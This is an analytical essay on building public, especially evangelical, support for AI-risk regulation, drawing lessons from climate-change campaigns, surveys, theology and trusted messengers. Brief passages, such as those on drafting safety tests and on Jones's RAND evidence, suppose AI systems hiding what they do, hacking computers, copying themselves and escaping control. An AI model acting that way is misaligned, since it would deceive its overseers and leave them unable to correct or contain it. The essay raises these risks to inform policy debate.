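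Support for controls was high after the warnings from AI company leaders in September 2026. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down. About 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 registered voters from the same weeks. In that survey, 58% opposed building superintelligence and 61% expected humans to keep little or no control over it.

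These are snapshots of opinion, so they can't show how much of the concern began with present harms. They do make the Seismic ranking seem slightly out of date, and existential risk might rank higher if someone repeated the test now.

### General rules and narrow laws

Campaigners disagree about what to do with this support. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that people who protest about jobs, surveillance and children are all reacting to one problem, which is that a few unaccountable investors and executives have too much power. Worrying about these things, he says, "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet," the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, cares most about extinction but thinks campaigners must take "side roads to get to the destination".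 He imagines talking to a family in Ohio about the father's unease with AI at his office, the data center going up behind the school, and the teenager doing nobody knows what on ChatGPT.

The strongest evidence for their side is that most people who expect AI to cause extinction don't treat AI as a top issue. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct. Only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues, and more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely left it off. Persuading more people that extinction is likely may therefore not change much, and concern about jobs or children might supply the missing urgency.

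The writer Anton Leicht argues against building such a movement in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, because safety advocates couldn't control it. He told Transformer that a popular movement would follow the causes that draw crowds, such as stopping data centers or protecting children, and drop existential risk. In his view, the field could also lose its best assets, the credibility of its experts and the public's vague approval of regulation. McCoy replies that staying out doesn't protect the issue, because Congress will legislate on AI anyway and organized groups will shape the result.

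The groups also want different things. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* finds little cohesion among striking Hollywood writers, neighbors of a data center and researchers who write about the singularity (the point at which AI outruns human understanding). The forum post *We are fighting a shared battle* counters that they all face the same companies. They do, and that may help fill a rally, but they still need different remedies, since a writer who wins payment for her scripts has no further dispute with the company.

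Trippenbach and colleagues agree with McCoy and Sherman, but more cautiously. They note that air quality, biodiversity and energy security were separate issues before they merged into "the environment". They think anger about suicides linked to chatbots could similarly lead to general rules that also cover catastrophic risks. But they admit that the response could stop at age limits or parental controls, which would calm the public without making regulators any more able to deal with dangerous systems.

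Whether a law reaches loss of control depends on its contents more than on the motives of the people who demanded it:

| Rule | Harm that could prompt it | What it could do about loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Age checks for chatbots | A teenager's suicide | Nothing |
| A local ban on data centers | Higher electricity bills | Little, if companies build elsewhere |
| Liability for damage | A teenager's suicide | Gives companies a reason for care, but nobody can collect after an extinction |
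| Safety tests before release | Chatbots that encourage self-harm | A lot, if the tests also cover dangerous abilities |
| Audits and protection for whistleblowers | Companies that hide known harms | Helps outsiders learn early that a system resists control |

The effect of the fourth rule depends heavily on how it is drafted. A law written after a suicide might require a company to check how its chatbot talks to unhappy teenagers. The company could pass that test with a system that is also good at breaking into computers and hiding what it does. A test before release would also come too late if the system escaped while the company was still using it internally. To cover these cases, someone who understands them has to help draft the bill and persuade sponsors who may see the extra clauses as a risk to a popular child-safety law.

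How campaigners explain the harm probably matters too. A parent who thinks that a chatbot encouraged her son because the company was greedy will want fines and age checks. If she learns that the company's engineers couldn't reliably make the chatbot behave as they intended, she also has a reason to worry about stronger systems. The second explanation is often at least partly true, so campaigners can use it to connect the two dangers without exaggerating. Nobody seems to have compared the effects of the two explanations.

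Attention is also limited. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result concerns individuals and leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, money and expertise. A voter can worry about two things at once more easily than a congressional committee can pass two AI bills in a year. After a child-safety law passes, the committee's members may feel they have dealt with AI.

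The mercury rule is the nearest precedent, and not a very hopeful one. Evangelicals didn't visibly come to believe in human-caused climate change afterward, although nobody tracked whether the rule's supporters in particular changed their minds. The remedy was also narrow. Coal plants released both mercury and carbon dioxide, but a utility could install equipment to capture the mercury and keep emitting about as much carbon dioxide as before. Some owners of old plants probably closed them rather than buy the equipment, which would have cut carbon emissions without persuading anyone about the climate.

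## Stewardship, idolatry, providence and the end times

Creation care rests on the doctrine of stewardship, which fits AI poorly because people made AI. Church leaders who talk about AI mostly turn to the Tower of Babel, idolatry and the belief that humans bear God's image. These doctrines give Christians good reasons to object to the pride of AI companies and to machines that replace friends, but much weaker reasons to expect people to lose control of AI. Two other beliefs, that God won't let people destroy the world and that the Bible has foretold its end, could make churchgoers less worried about any global catastrophe, though the effect is probably smaller than many environmentalists assume.

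### Stewardship at one remove

A chatbot belongs to the company that trained it, so it's hard to see how anyone holds it in trust for God. But a farmhand who uses dynamite near his employer's barn should be careful because the barn isn't his. Christians have the same kind of reason to be careful with AI if it could kill people or ruin the land.

The argument therefore needs one more step for AI than for a polluted river, because the listener must first believe that AI could do that much damage, and the doctrine doesn't establish whether it could. Some Christians instead apply stewardship to the human gift for invention, but people can waste a gift as well as misuse it. In Jesus's parable of the talents, the master punishes the servant who buried his money out of fear, and an AI executive could quote that parable to argue for developing AI.

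Stewardship messages have had some effect on climate opinion. *Green as the gospel* describes three studies with 1,389 people. In one, according to the University of Illinois, 588 participants read one of three articles. The first used Bible passages to support stewardship, the second used them to support dominion (the belief that God gave people the earth to use for their own benefit), and the third covered a different topic. Religious participants who read the stewardship article expressed more concern about climate change than those who read the other articles.

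These beliefs may be weakly held, though. *Divine attribution?* (Djupe and Burge, 2022) analyzes a 2012 telephone survey in which 1,018 Americans chose between a dominion statement and a stewardship statement. When interviewers read the dominion statement first, 21% of people chose it. When they read it second, 55% did. The change was smaller among evangelicals, from 28.5% to 38.4%. If the order of two statements can change so many answers, a preacher could probably change them too, in either direction.

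### Babel, idols and the image of God

In Genesis 11, people start building the Tower of Babel to reach heaven and make a name for themselves, and God stops them by confusing their language. According to *Will the Pope Owe an Apology to AI?* (Berg, 2026), Pope Leo XIV uses the story in his encyclical to depict ambitious builders who never ask what they are building. The story suits a critic of AI companies because its builders are capable as well as proud, and God says that nothing they plan will be impossible for them. But God stops them before they finish and the tower hurts nobody, so a listener might conclude that he will intervene again.

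Idolatry means worshipping something people have made, or anything else that isn't God. AI executives have made the accusation easy. Sam Altman has talked of a "magical intelligence in the sky", and the engineer Anthony Levandowski founded a church to worship superintelligence, as Jones (2025) recounts in *God, Humanity and AI*. Christianity Today offers preachers a sermon illustration, *Will AI Make Us Like Gods?*, which warns against the "open idolatry of some AGI boosters". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most mental tasks.)

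Calling AI an idol may not convey that it is dangerous, because the Bible usually mocks idols for being weak. The idols in Psalm 115 have mouths but can't speak, and feet but can't walk. A preacher who calls AI an idol may mean only that people put too much trust in a clever gadget. A churchgoer could agree and still doubt that AI will ever be powerful enough to do much harm.

The third doctrine comes from Genesis 1:27, where God creates humans in his own image. Christians take this to mean that every person has a worth no machine can have. That is a good reason to object to AI companions, or to companies that treat workers as replaceable. But it also gives some Christians a reason to doubt that AI could ever match human intelligence. In 2023, the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Christians shouldn’t fear AI, they should partner with it* predicted that human-level intelligence would remain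 elusive for a while, and suggested that the difficulty of copying God's design should fill Christians with awe. AI has since improved much faster than that essay suggested it would. A believer who thinks God made human intelligence unique may still expect the next system to fall short.

The image of God does bear on loss of control in one way, because in the next verse God tells the first humans to rule over the other living things. Machines that people couldn't correct would upset that order, and a Christian could object to this even if the machines treated everyone well. The evangelical leaders who wrote to President Trump in May 2025 came close to making this objection when they said they wanted AI tools that cure diseases, "but not autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control", according to Patheos' *AI and Public Theology* (2025).

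However, it is up to computer scientists to determine whether anyone could control such machines. Jones goes further than most religious writers in connecting these doctrines to loss of control. He uses the Bible to explain why losing control would matter, but he can't use it to judge how likely that is, so he takes his evidence from a RAND study of warning signs in advanced models, such as deception and the ability to copy themselves.

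On climate, beliefs about the facts also seem to have mattered more than doctrine. In Djupe and Burge's full analysis, being an evangelical had about a third as much influence on support for government action as believing that humans cause climate change. Among people who accepted the human cause, evangelicals were no different from anyone else. If the same is true of AI, churchgoers who think AI could escape human control won't need a special doctrine to support rules to prevent it, and those who don't think so are unlikely to support such rules because of the story of Babel.

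### "God is in control"

In 2017 Tim Walberg, a Republican congressman from Michigan, told a town hall that God could take care of climate change if it turned out to be a real problem. *Telling Americans God is In Control of Earth's Future Saps Their Concern* quotes him and William Wolfe, a Southern Baptist activist who wrote in 2022 that the world will end when God decides "and not a moment before."

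In a 2014 survey, about four in ten Americans agreed with a similar claim, that God would not allow humans to destroy the earth, according to ATTN's *4 in 10 Americans Believe That God Won't Allow Humans to Destroy* (2014). But only 2% of climate skeptics in the survey gave God's control as the reason for their skepticism. People may not know their own reasons, so an experiment is useful.

In *Belief in Divine (Versus Human) Control of Earth Affects Perceived Threat*, Kane and Perry (2024) began with a survey of 5,321 people. Those who agreed more strongly that God wouldn't let humans destroy the earth were less concerned about climate change, even after the researchers accounted for politics and other religious characteristics. Kane and Perry then ran an experiment with 3,333 people. Some read an invented article reporting that religious scholars agree that God, not humanity, controls the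 earth's future. Others read a nearly identical article in which the scholars said the opposite, and a third group read nothing.

People who read that God was in control thought climate change was less serious and saw less need for new policies than people who read that humans were in control. They were also less likely to request climate information from a federal science agency. But the article about human control had the stronger influence. The experiment therefore supports the claim that reminding people of their responsibility raises concern more strongly than it supports the claim that talk of providence (God's care for and government of the world) lowers it. That's fairly good news for campaigners, who can talk about human responsibility without attacking anyone's trust in God.

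Trust in God's control may also weaken the link between what people believe and what they do. In one study in *Religiosity Moderates the Link Between Environmental Beliefs and Pro-Environmental Support*, Eom, Saad and Kim (2020) asked half the participants to read a passage describing God as the ultimate controller of the world, and the other half to read about why Pluto lost its status as a planet. The British Psychological Society reports that people's climate beliefs predicted their intentions less well when they thought of God as more controlling. A churchgoer who thinks of God this way might accept a warning about AI and still feel that the outcome isn't up to her.

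Nobody seems to have repeated these experiments with AI. Human extinction probably conflicts with Christian belief more directly than climate change does, because many Christians expect Jesus to return while people are still alive. In 1 Thessalonians 4, Paul writes about believers who will be alive when Jesus returns. A speaker who predicts that AI will kill everyone is asking these Christians to doubt part of their faith as well as accept a claim about AI.

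Losing control of AI doesn't raise this problem, as long as people survive it. The Bible is full of plagues, famines and cruel rulers, and in Jeremiah God lets Babylon dominate Israel and its neighbors for seventy years. A campaigner can warn that people may be unable to correct AI systems for generations without contradicting her audience's beliefs about the end of the world.

Christians also have old replies to the idea that trusting God means doing nothing. One is that God often protects people through their own good sense. In Genesis 41, God warns Pharaoh in a dream that seven years of famine are coming, and Joseph responds by storing grain. Another is that relying on rescue can be a sin. When the devil tells Jesus to jump off the temple because angels will catch him, Jesus refuses to put God to the test.

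After Noah's flood, God promised never to destroy the earth by water again. Wolfe takes that promise as a reason not to worry about warming. But James Bhagwan, the Pacific church leader who spoke about American comfort at the Dubai summit, told Christianity Today that the promise means the sea's destruction of his islands can't be God's doing, so "It is us!"

Christians who are confident about how history ends can also support rules. In their 2023 resolution on AI, the Southern Baptists ask Christians to approach the technology with "eschatological hope" (hope based on what God will do at the end of time) instead of fear. They also call on government and industry leaders to regulate AI with "the utmost care", in a passage Jones quotes.

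### Does expecting the end make people passive?

Many American evangelicals expect the rapture, when Jesus will take believers up to heaven before the worst disasters begin. Environmentalists have long suspected that these evangelicals see no point in looking after a planet that will soon end. In *End-Times Theology, the Shadow of the Future, and Public Resistance*, Barker and Bearce (2013) argued that people who expect the world to end have a shorter time horizon for humanity, so they are less willing to make sacrifices now for benefits that arrive later.

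Barker and Bearce used a 2007 national survey and counted the 56% of respondents who said that Jesus will return to earth someday as end-times believers. HuffPost's *Religious Belief In Second Coming Of Christ Could Slow Global Warming Action* reports that, after accounting for ideology, demographics, views of the Bible and distrust of the media, they found that this belief reduced the probability of strongly agreeing that the government should act on global warming by more than 12%. It raised the probability of disagreeing by more than 10%. Nature World News (2013) puts the effect at almost 20% when the analysis leaves out party, ideology and media distrust, so those three factors may account for about two-fifths of the raw difference.

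The survey question was a poor measure of belief because it grouped people who expect the rapture this year with Catholics who recite the Nicene Creed but plan decades ahead. The creed has included the return of Jesus since at least 381, as the evangelical writer Joe Carter pointed out in Religion & Liberty Online's *Is Belief in the Second Coming of Christ Bad for Creation?*

The question about global warming had problems too. It asked whether warming "requires immediate government action" to prevent environmental devastation and "catastrophic loss of life". In Religion Dispatches' *Does End Time Belief Really Cause Climate Change Apathy?*, a researcher who had spent 14 months interviewing conservative Christians objects that people could reject this statement because they distrust the government or dislike the word "catastrophic". Members of all nine focus groups thought scientists were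 predicting an apocalypse, and they rejected the prediction because they believed that only the Bible foretells how the world will end. Warnings to churches about extinction from AI could also sound like a rival prophecy.

The same researcher did find some people who fit the stereotype. At a small-town Pentecostal church where the pastor preached that the last days had begun, a woman called Julie felt sorry for polar bears but thought their fate was part of the world "coming to an end like it's supposed to." Most people in the study rejected this reasoning, including Jessa, who said that "the Bible didn't tell us to be stupid." They expected Jesus to return, but they also had bank accounts and sent their children to college.

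Newer surveys mostly support the skeptics. Djupe and Burge used a stricter measure, whether people expected the end described in Revelation to come in their lifetime, and only 13% did. This belief was associated with opposition to climate action, but the association disappeared once the analysis included other religious beliefs, such as the belief that God controls everything that happens, except for a small effect among people who thought the weather was getting more extreme. So if theology makes people passive, belief in God's control seems a more likely cause than belief that the end is near.

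Black Protestants don't fit the idea that expecting the end times makes people dismiss climate change. In a Pew survey, 76% of them believed that we are living in the end times, compared with 63% of evangelicals, according to ChurchLeaders' *39% of Americans Believe the World Is Ending*. Yet in PRRI's 2023 figures, Black Protestants were almost twice as likely as white evangelicals to accept that humans are causing climate change.

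The most relevant study for AI is Billet, White and colleagues (2026), *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*. They asked 1,409 Americans when and how the world would end, who would cause it, whether they could influence it, and whether the end would be good or bad. Nearly a third expected the world to end in their lifetime. Each participant then answered questions about one of five kinds of global risk, including technological risks such as AI.

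*Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports that people who thought the end of the world was near rated the risks as more severe and were more willing to support extreme measures against them. People who thought humans would cause the end also saw greater risk. But those who thought God would cause it were less willing to support extreme measures, and evangelicals scored high on that belief. These patterns held when the researchers accounted for conservatism and religious fundamentalism. People who thought the end would be a good thing tolerated more risk but also supported more extreme action, which the researchers couldn't explain.

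The results are correlations, so the beliefs may not have caused the attitudes. With participants split into five groups, only about 280 would have answered about technology, a category that included disinformation as well as AI. The extreme measures included martial law, which people might oppose for reasons unrelated to the apocalypse. Still, the study suggests that it is more useful to know whether people think humans play a part in the end of the world than whether they expect it.

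### Revelation in the pulpit

*AI Has a God Problem* (Higgins, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report from October, describes a recent Sunday sermon at Gospel Light Baptist Church in Orangeburg, South Carolina. Pastor Joseph Hutchinson told the church that "AI wants to be God." He began with the Book of Revelation and explained how AI would fit into the end times. Hutchinson, 74, preached the sermon because his congregation of about 150 kept asking him about AI. He said that in roughly 50 years as a preacher he had never heard so much anxiety about anything, including wars and the economy.

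Hutchinson's congregation raised the subject of AI before he did. This is one small church, but it differs from what happened with climate change, when many pastors who accepted the science kept quiet about it. Some of them had reason to fear the skeptics in their congregations.

Preachers can also draw on Revelation for an idol with some power. In chapter 13, people make an image of a beast, and the image can speak and have anyone who refuses to worship it killed. Nobody can buy or sell without the beast's mark. People who have dealt with a chatbot over a blocked bank card may find this more relevant than the silent idols of Psalm 115. Jones similarly predicts that future AI systems will lead people astray less like the golden calf and "more like the figures of apocalyptic prophecy."

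It's less clear what this kind of alarm leads people to do. Hutchinson told Higgins that when people hear predictions of doom, they conclude that "the preacher must have been right". That gives them a reason to return to church, but not obviously a reason to call a senator. In the study by Billet and colleagues, people who believed the end was near tended to support drastic action more, while those who believed God would cause the end tended to support it less. A sermon on Revelation will often encourage both beliefs.

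The two can still lead to political demands, though. Jones's essay appeared on a website of the Seventh-day Adventists, whose church grew out of a movement that expected Jesus to return in the 1840s. Jones ends it by asking for licensing, safety standards and legal liability for AI companies.

### Thiel's Antichrist

Peter Thiel, a venture capitalist who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, uses the end times to argue against restraining science. In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is a deceiver who gains power over the world before Jesus returns. Thiel thinks the Antichrist might have looked like a mad scientist in earlier centuries. According to Fortune (2026), he says the modern version would be a "Luddite who wants to stop all science", and he named the climate activist Greta Thunberg and the AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky as examples.

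Thiel argues, roughly, that new technology frightens people and they ask for protection. In his view, only a very powerful authority could restrain a technology everywhere, so anyone who promises to keep the world safe from AI has an excuse to seek control of it. He therefore thinks the fear of one apocalypse helps to bring about another. In AFP's *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025), he warns that people who want limits on technology could bring about the destruction of the United States and a global totalitarian government.

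Thiel first made the case at length in four private lectures in San Francisco in September 2025, and recordings leaked the next month. He repeated the series near the Vatican in March 2026, and by July he had co-written two essays on the subject for First Things, a conservative religious journal, according to Fortune (2026).

Long before Thiel, some evangelicals used a version of his argument against climate policy. Ricker (2020) describes warnings that global climate initiatives could be an apocalyptic trap set by Satan. Thiel has applied an existing suspicion of world government to a new subject, which may help his argument spread among people who have never heard of First Things.

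The argument is stronger against measures to prevent loss of control than against rules on present harms. Texas can make a chatbot company check its users' ages without a world government. A worldwide halt to superintelligence would need inspections and some way to punish countries that cheated, so it's reasonable to ask who would hold those powers and how anyone could take them back. Campaigners should have an answer ready, including for listeners who aren't concerned about the Antichrist.

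The weakness in Thiel's doctrine is that unrestrained AI could also produce a world ruler. A company or government that controlled a superintelligence might not need anyone's consent to rule, and if nobody controlled it, the system itself could hold the power. Jones worries about both possibilities. Thiel also invests in technology, so the doctrine favors his business, although that doesn't make it false.

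It is unknown how many churchgoers accept Thiel's reading. Andrea Sparks, who co-founded a Texas group that warns about online child exploitation, told Chow that "it blew my mind" to hear regulation described as part of the Antichrist's mission. The pastor James Emery White summarizes Thiel as arguing that AI could help bring about the Antichrist, but leaves out what Thiel said about AI's critics. Other Christians who hear "AI" and "Antichrist" together may also assume that AI is the danger.

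## Scientists and clergy as trusted messengers

An evangelical who distrusts climate scientists may still listen to one who goes to a church like hers. Campaigners have used such speakers for more than twenty years, and several studies found that they change minds, although it's less clear that shared faith is the reason. The method is harder to apply to the risk of losing control of AI. Few prominent Christians are experts on advanced AI, and some of those who comment on it doubt that it could kill everyone. AI experts also disagree about catastrophe much more than climate scientists disagree about warming.

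### Expertise and shared faith

Listeners judge whether a speaker knows the subject and whether he means well. A secular climatologist may know the subject but seem to an evangelical to have a political agenda. A pastor has his congregation's trust but probably hasn't studied climate science. A scientist who shares the audience's faith can settle both doubts.

In *Religious identity cues increase vaccination intentions and trust in medical experts*, Chu, Pink and Willer (2021) separated the effect of shared faith from that of scientific expertise by keeping the expert the same and changing only the religious information people received. They recruited 1,765 unvaccinated American Christians. Everyone read a biography of Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health, watched him answer questions about Covid-19 vaccines, and read an essay about doctors who endorsed them.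 A randomly chosen group got versions in which the biography called Collins a Christian, he opened the video by declaring his trust in Jesus, and the essay mentioned that many medical experts are religious.

On 100-point scales, that group trusted Collins 8.4 points more than the others did and were 14.2 points more inclined to think he shared their values, but their intention to get vaccinated rose by only 1.5 points. The effects were larger among more religious people, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to reach churchgoers. Outside the experiment, however, *Talking with Each Other about Science*, a review of a book by Collins, notes that white evangelicals were the Americans most likely to refuse the vaccine.

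### How John Houghton persuaded Richard Cizik

John Houghton was a Welsh physicist and the chief editor of the first three reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. He was also an evangelical who called his decision to follow Christ the most important choice of his life. After the first report came out in 1990, he realized that careful science alone wouldn't move governments, and by 1995 he was talking about climate change as sin, according to Christianity Today's *Why the UN’s Dire Climate Change Report Is Dedicated to an Evangelical* (2021).

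Houghton and Calvin DeWitt, an environmental scientist from Wisconsin, brought American and British evangelicals together with leading climate scientists for three days in Oxford. (Cizik dates the conference to 2002, while Houghton gave 2001 in an interview. Jim Ball's report for Good Faith Media, *Evangelicals Address Global Warming at Oxford Conference*, mentions that Robert Watson had recently lost the chair of the IPCC, which happened in April 2002, so Cizik is probably right.)

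Cizik, the NAE's chief lobbyist, arrived at the conference thinking that scientists were still arguing about warming and that he didn't need to take a side. In Big Think's *What changed your mind about climate change?*, he compares the effect of the evidence on him to the conversion on the road to Damascus. Then Houghton told him, "If you're persuaded of the science, you can't be quiet." Cizik signed the conference's declaration, which urged countries to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty that limited emissions. He expected speaking out to hurt him, because even his closest friends were against it. He resigned six years later, though mainly over other remarks.

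By Cizik's account, the science changed his mind and a fellow Christian convinced him to say so in public. Some of the scientists at Oxford weren't Christians, but Houghton told Henderson (*Reason and light*, 2006) that the honesty and humility of all of them had impressed Cizik. So shared faith may have mattered more for what Cizik did than for what he believed. Chu and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with a big gain in trust and a small one in intended action, but they used a video, which does much less to move people to act than a personal appeal from someone they have just spent three days with.

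Houghton also helped persuade Rick Warren and the British evangelical leader John Stott to take up climate change. He was very good at convincing leaders, but the ECI later showed that little of their conviction spread to ordinary churchgoers.

### Katharine Hayhoe and Jessica Moerman

Katharine Hayhoe has spent more of her time on ordinary audiences. She is a Canadian who moved to Lubbock, Texas, when her husband, Andrew Farley, became a professor there and the pastor of a small evangelical church. He had grown up thinking of environmentalism as a left-wing cause, and Bangor Daily News' *Spreading the global warming gospel* (2011) reports that he was the first person she tried to persuade. She evidently succeeded, because the couple later wrote a book about global warming for Christians. By 2017 she was also making an online video series and had been a lead author of a US government climate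 report, according to McSweeney's *The Carbon Brief Interview* (2017).

Hayhoe explains climate change in terms that need no scientific training. She tells students who think a degree or two of warming sounds trivial that they would be getting sick if their own temperature rose that much. But according to a profile in Guernica, the secular left received her message far more warmly than the religious right did.

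Jessica Moerman is a scientist, a pastor and a campaigner. According to the Evangelical Environmental Network's *Staff* page, she has a doctorate in earth and atmospheric sciences from Georgia Tech, runs the network and sits on the NAE's board. According to Sojourners' *What It's Like to Be an Evangelical Climate Scientist*, she studied ancient climates in Malaysian caves and Kenyan lake beds, but she begins with scripture when she talks about today's climate. Researchers have tested the effects of Hayhoe's talks twice, but nobody seems to have measured the effects of Moerman's.

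### The lecture studies

Webb and Hayhoe (2017), in *Assessing the Influence of an Educational Presentation on Climate Change Beliefs*, surveyed 88 students at Houghton College, an evangelical college in New York, about climate change before and after one of Katharine Hayhoe's lectures. One group heard the lecture live, another watched a recording, and a third watched a shorter recording that left out her answers to common misconceptions.

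About half of the students were conservatives and Republicans, and 63% were evangelicals, according to the blogger dana1981 (2017), in *Katharine Hayhoe is successfully convincing doubtful evangelicals about climate change*. The lecture lasted between 33 and 53 minutes, depending on the version, and about six minutes of it dealt with Christian ethics. These are the shares of students whose answers moved toward Hayhoe's position:

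| Subject of the question | Students who moved toward her position |
|---|---|
| Global warming is happening | 48% |
| Humans are causing it | 39% |
| Scientists agree about it | 27% |
| How worried the student is | 52% |
| How high a priority it should be | 55% |
| How much harm it will do | 67% |

Most of the other students didn't change their answers. The percentages count every student who moved, so one who became slightly surer of something she already believed counts as much as one who stopped denying it. All three groups gained. Webb and Hayhoe found no significant difference between the live lecture and the recording, or between the full and shortened recordings, but with about 30 students in each group, they could easily have missed a moderate difference. If a recording does work nearly as well as a visit, one good speaker can reach many colleges.

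The follow-up study, *Changing Evangelical Minds on Climate Change* (Hayhoe, Bloom and Webb, 2019), used a recording at three evangelical institutions: Houghton, Dallas Baptist University in Texas and Tyndale in Toronto. Students answered six questions from an established survey on global warming before and after watching it. Some saw an extended version in which Hayhoe explained how her faith relates to the subject, and others saw only the science.

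Belief in global warming and concern about it rose at all three colleges. The biggest change came at Dallas Baptist, which had the most conservative students, where the share who thought global warming was happening went from 51% to 87%, according to Physics World's *Evangelical source changes evangelical minds on climate* (2019). When students there took the survey again a month later, they were still significantly above where they had started on most questions. The researchers didn't repeat the survey at the other two colleges.

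Students who saw only the science gained as much as those who also saw the Christian material, except on a question about Christian responsibility. This gives campaigners reason to doubt that finding the right Bible verses is worth a lot of effort.

### What the lecture studies can't show

The studies' main weakness is their comparison groups. Every student saw some version of the lecture, so part of the gain may come from students guessing what the survey was meant to measure. Evangelical students' views shifted after an evangelical scientist spoke to them, but no group heard the same talk from a secular scientist, so the studies can't show that her being an evangelical contributed to the shift.

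Doug Hayhoe, who wrote both studies, suggests that the host may matter more than the speaker. An evangelical college that shows the lecture implicitly vouches for the speaker's claims, so a gifted secular scientist might do just as well there. This is a guess, because no group watched the lecture at a secular college. If he's right, a church that couldn't find a Christian expert on superintelligence could invite a secular one, and the pastor's introduction would lead the congregation to trust the expert.

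Doug Hayhoe is also Katharine Hayhoe's father. In The Christian Post's *What if evangelical students heard more than one side*, Calvin Beisner of the Cornwall Alliance complained that the 2019 paper never mentions the relationship. He also thought it unsurprising that students who hear one side of an argument move toward that side. Beisner has his own interest, since the paper calls for a new evangelical alliance to counter groups like his, but both complaints are fair. In the experiment by McCright and colleagues, a message denying climate change had more effect than the messages supporting action. Students at Dallas Baptist would hear plenty of such denial after they graduated, and a survey one month later can't show how many kept their new views.

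A trial outside colleges had smaller effects. For a month, researchers showed Republicans online videos about climate science from speakers they were likely to trust, including evangelicals and retired military officers (The Journalist's Resource, *After an experimental online advertising campaign, Republicans shifted their views*). They surveyed 1,600 people in the targeted districts before and after. *Tailored messaging increases understanding of climate change* (2021) reports that Republicans' understanding of the dangers rose by several percentage points. That is probably a better guide to a real campaign's likely effect than the 36-point jump at Dallas Baptist. The trial doesn't isolate the effect of faith, though, because the retired officers may have persuaded people as much as the evangelicals did.

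### Why clergy keep quiet

Pastors can reach churchgoers without paid advertising, but they rarely talk to them about the environment. Pew Research Center's *What Political Issues Do Americans Hear About in Church?* (2026) reports a survey of 1,391 people who attend services at least monthly. Only 24% had heard their clergy speak about the environment in the past few months, and among white evangelicals the figure was 13%. White evangelical pastors do address controversial subjects, since 43% of white evangelicals had heard about abortion and 42% about homosexuality.

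The fullest study of this silence is Syropoulos and Sparkman (2025), *Most Christian American religious leaders silently believe in climate change*. In its survey of religious leaders, nearly 90% accepted some human role in climate change. In one of its two surveys of other Christians, 987 people guessed what share of religious leaders accept this, and their guesses were 39 to 45 percentage points too low.

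The other was an experiment with 959 people. Those who learned the real figure became more likely to think that fellow church members believed in climate change and were open to discussing it. They also became more likely to think that climate action fitted their church's values and that voting for politicians who oppose it did not. Some also felt more comfortable raising the subject at church, but only in certain liberal and moderate congregations, according to ASU News' *Majority of American religious leaders silently believe in climate change* (2025).

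These are mostly changes in what people think their church believes, which is different from changing their own views or actions. The 90% figure also overstates the leaders' agreement, because it includes those who see only a minor human role.

Fear of conservative congregations doesn't fully explain religious leaders' silence on climate change. Boston College's *Climate silence* reports that Syropoulos and Sparkman expected leaders to be quieter when their members were more conservative than the leaders themselves, but silence was common either way. Syropoulos told Walker (2026), in *The climate conversation many US pastors avoid*, that some pastors may feel ill-equipped or think it isn't their role.

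Some congregations punish pastors who speak out. Ken Taylor, who preaches at a Lutheran church in Maryland, told Walker that a "very loud minority" accuse him of bringing politics into the pulpit, and some people have left. Bradley Mattson, an Episcopal priest in Pennsylvania, started by giving his members fresh vegetables, moved on to gardens for pollinators, and only later got the church involved in protecting the watershed. Most members have gone along with it. That approach would be hard to copy for superintelligence because there is no obvious first step as simple and practical as giving people vegetables.

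It's also uncertain how much clergy would achieve by speaking up. *Does mentioning religious leaders’ support for environmental protection influence respondents’ answers* (Alper 2022) describes an experiment with more than 3,000 Americans. A third read that Pope Francis, NAE leaders and others had called reducing environmental harm a moral and religious duty. Another third read a similar sentence about scientists, and the rest read neither. Everyone then answered two questions about the environment.

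Neither sentence made much difference overall. Catholics who read either sentence became more likely to say that humans harm the environment. White evangelicals who read about religious leaders became 10 points less likely to say so, but the group was so small that this could be chance. The result suggests that campaigners shouldn't expect much from a list of religious names at the top of a leaflet. Pastors may still have influence, since reading one sentence about distant leaders is a poor substitute for listening to one's own pastor for years.

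Churchgoers are divided about whether they want to hear about AI from the pulpit. In a Lifeway Research survey reported in Christianity Today's *Young, Educated, and Urban Pastors Are Most Likely to Use AI* (2026), 42% of Protestant churchgoers said they would value a sermon that applied biblical principles to AI, and 43% disagreed. Among those aged 30 to 49, 53% would value one, compared with 33% of those 65 and older. Barna, a firm that studies religion, found that one in three practicing Christians want their pastor's guidance on AI, although practicing Christians as a group use it more than pastors do. Pastors who felt unqualified to speak about climate may feel even less qualified to speak about a technology that many of their congregants understand better than they do.

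### Christians who speak about AI

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest AI equivalent to the IPCC's assessments, but its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, doesn't speak to evangelicals as one of them. Christians with technical knowledge of AI include Rosalind Picard of MIT, who founded affective computing, the field that builds machines to recognize and respond to emotion, and Derek Schuurman, who teaches computer science at Calvin University, a Christian institution in Michigan. Neither is known mainly for warnings about catastrophe, though Picard wrote in 1997 that the more freedom a machine has, the more it will need moral standards.

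Others combine some technical training with theology. Noreen Herzfeld has taught computer science and religion, and writes largely about whether a person can have a real relationship with a machine. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advised Pope Francis on AI, works on building ethical limits into algorithms. Their subjects are closer to present harms than to loss of control of AI.

John Lennox, a retired Oxford mathematician, gives more attention to catastrophe. His book *2084* discusses superhuman AI alongside biblical prophecies about the end times. But his academic work was in pure mathematics, and he can't learn from Scripture whether engineers will be able to control such a system. An audience that trusts Lennox on God may also trust him on AI, but more because of his faith and general reputation than any work on AI.

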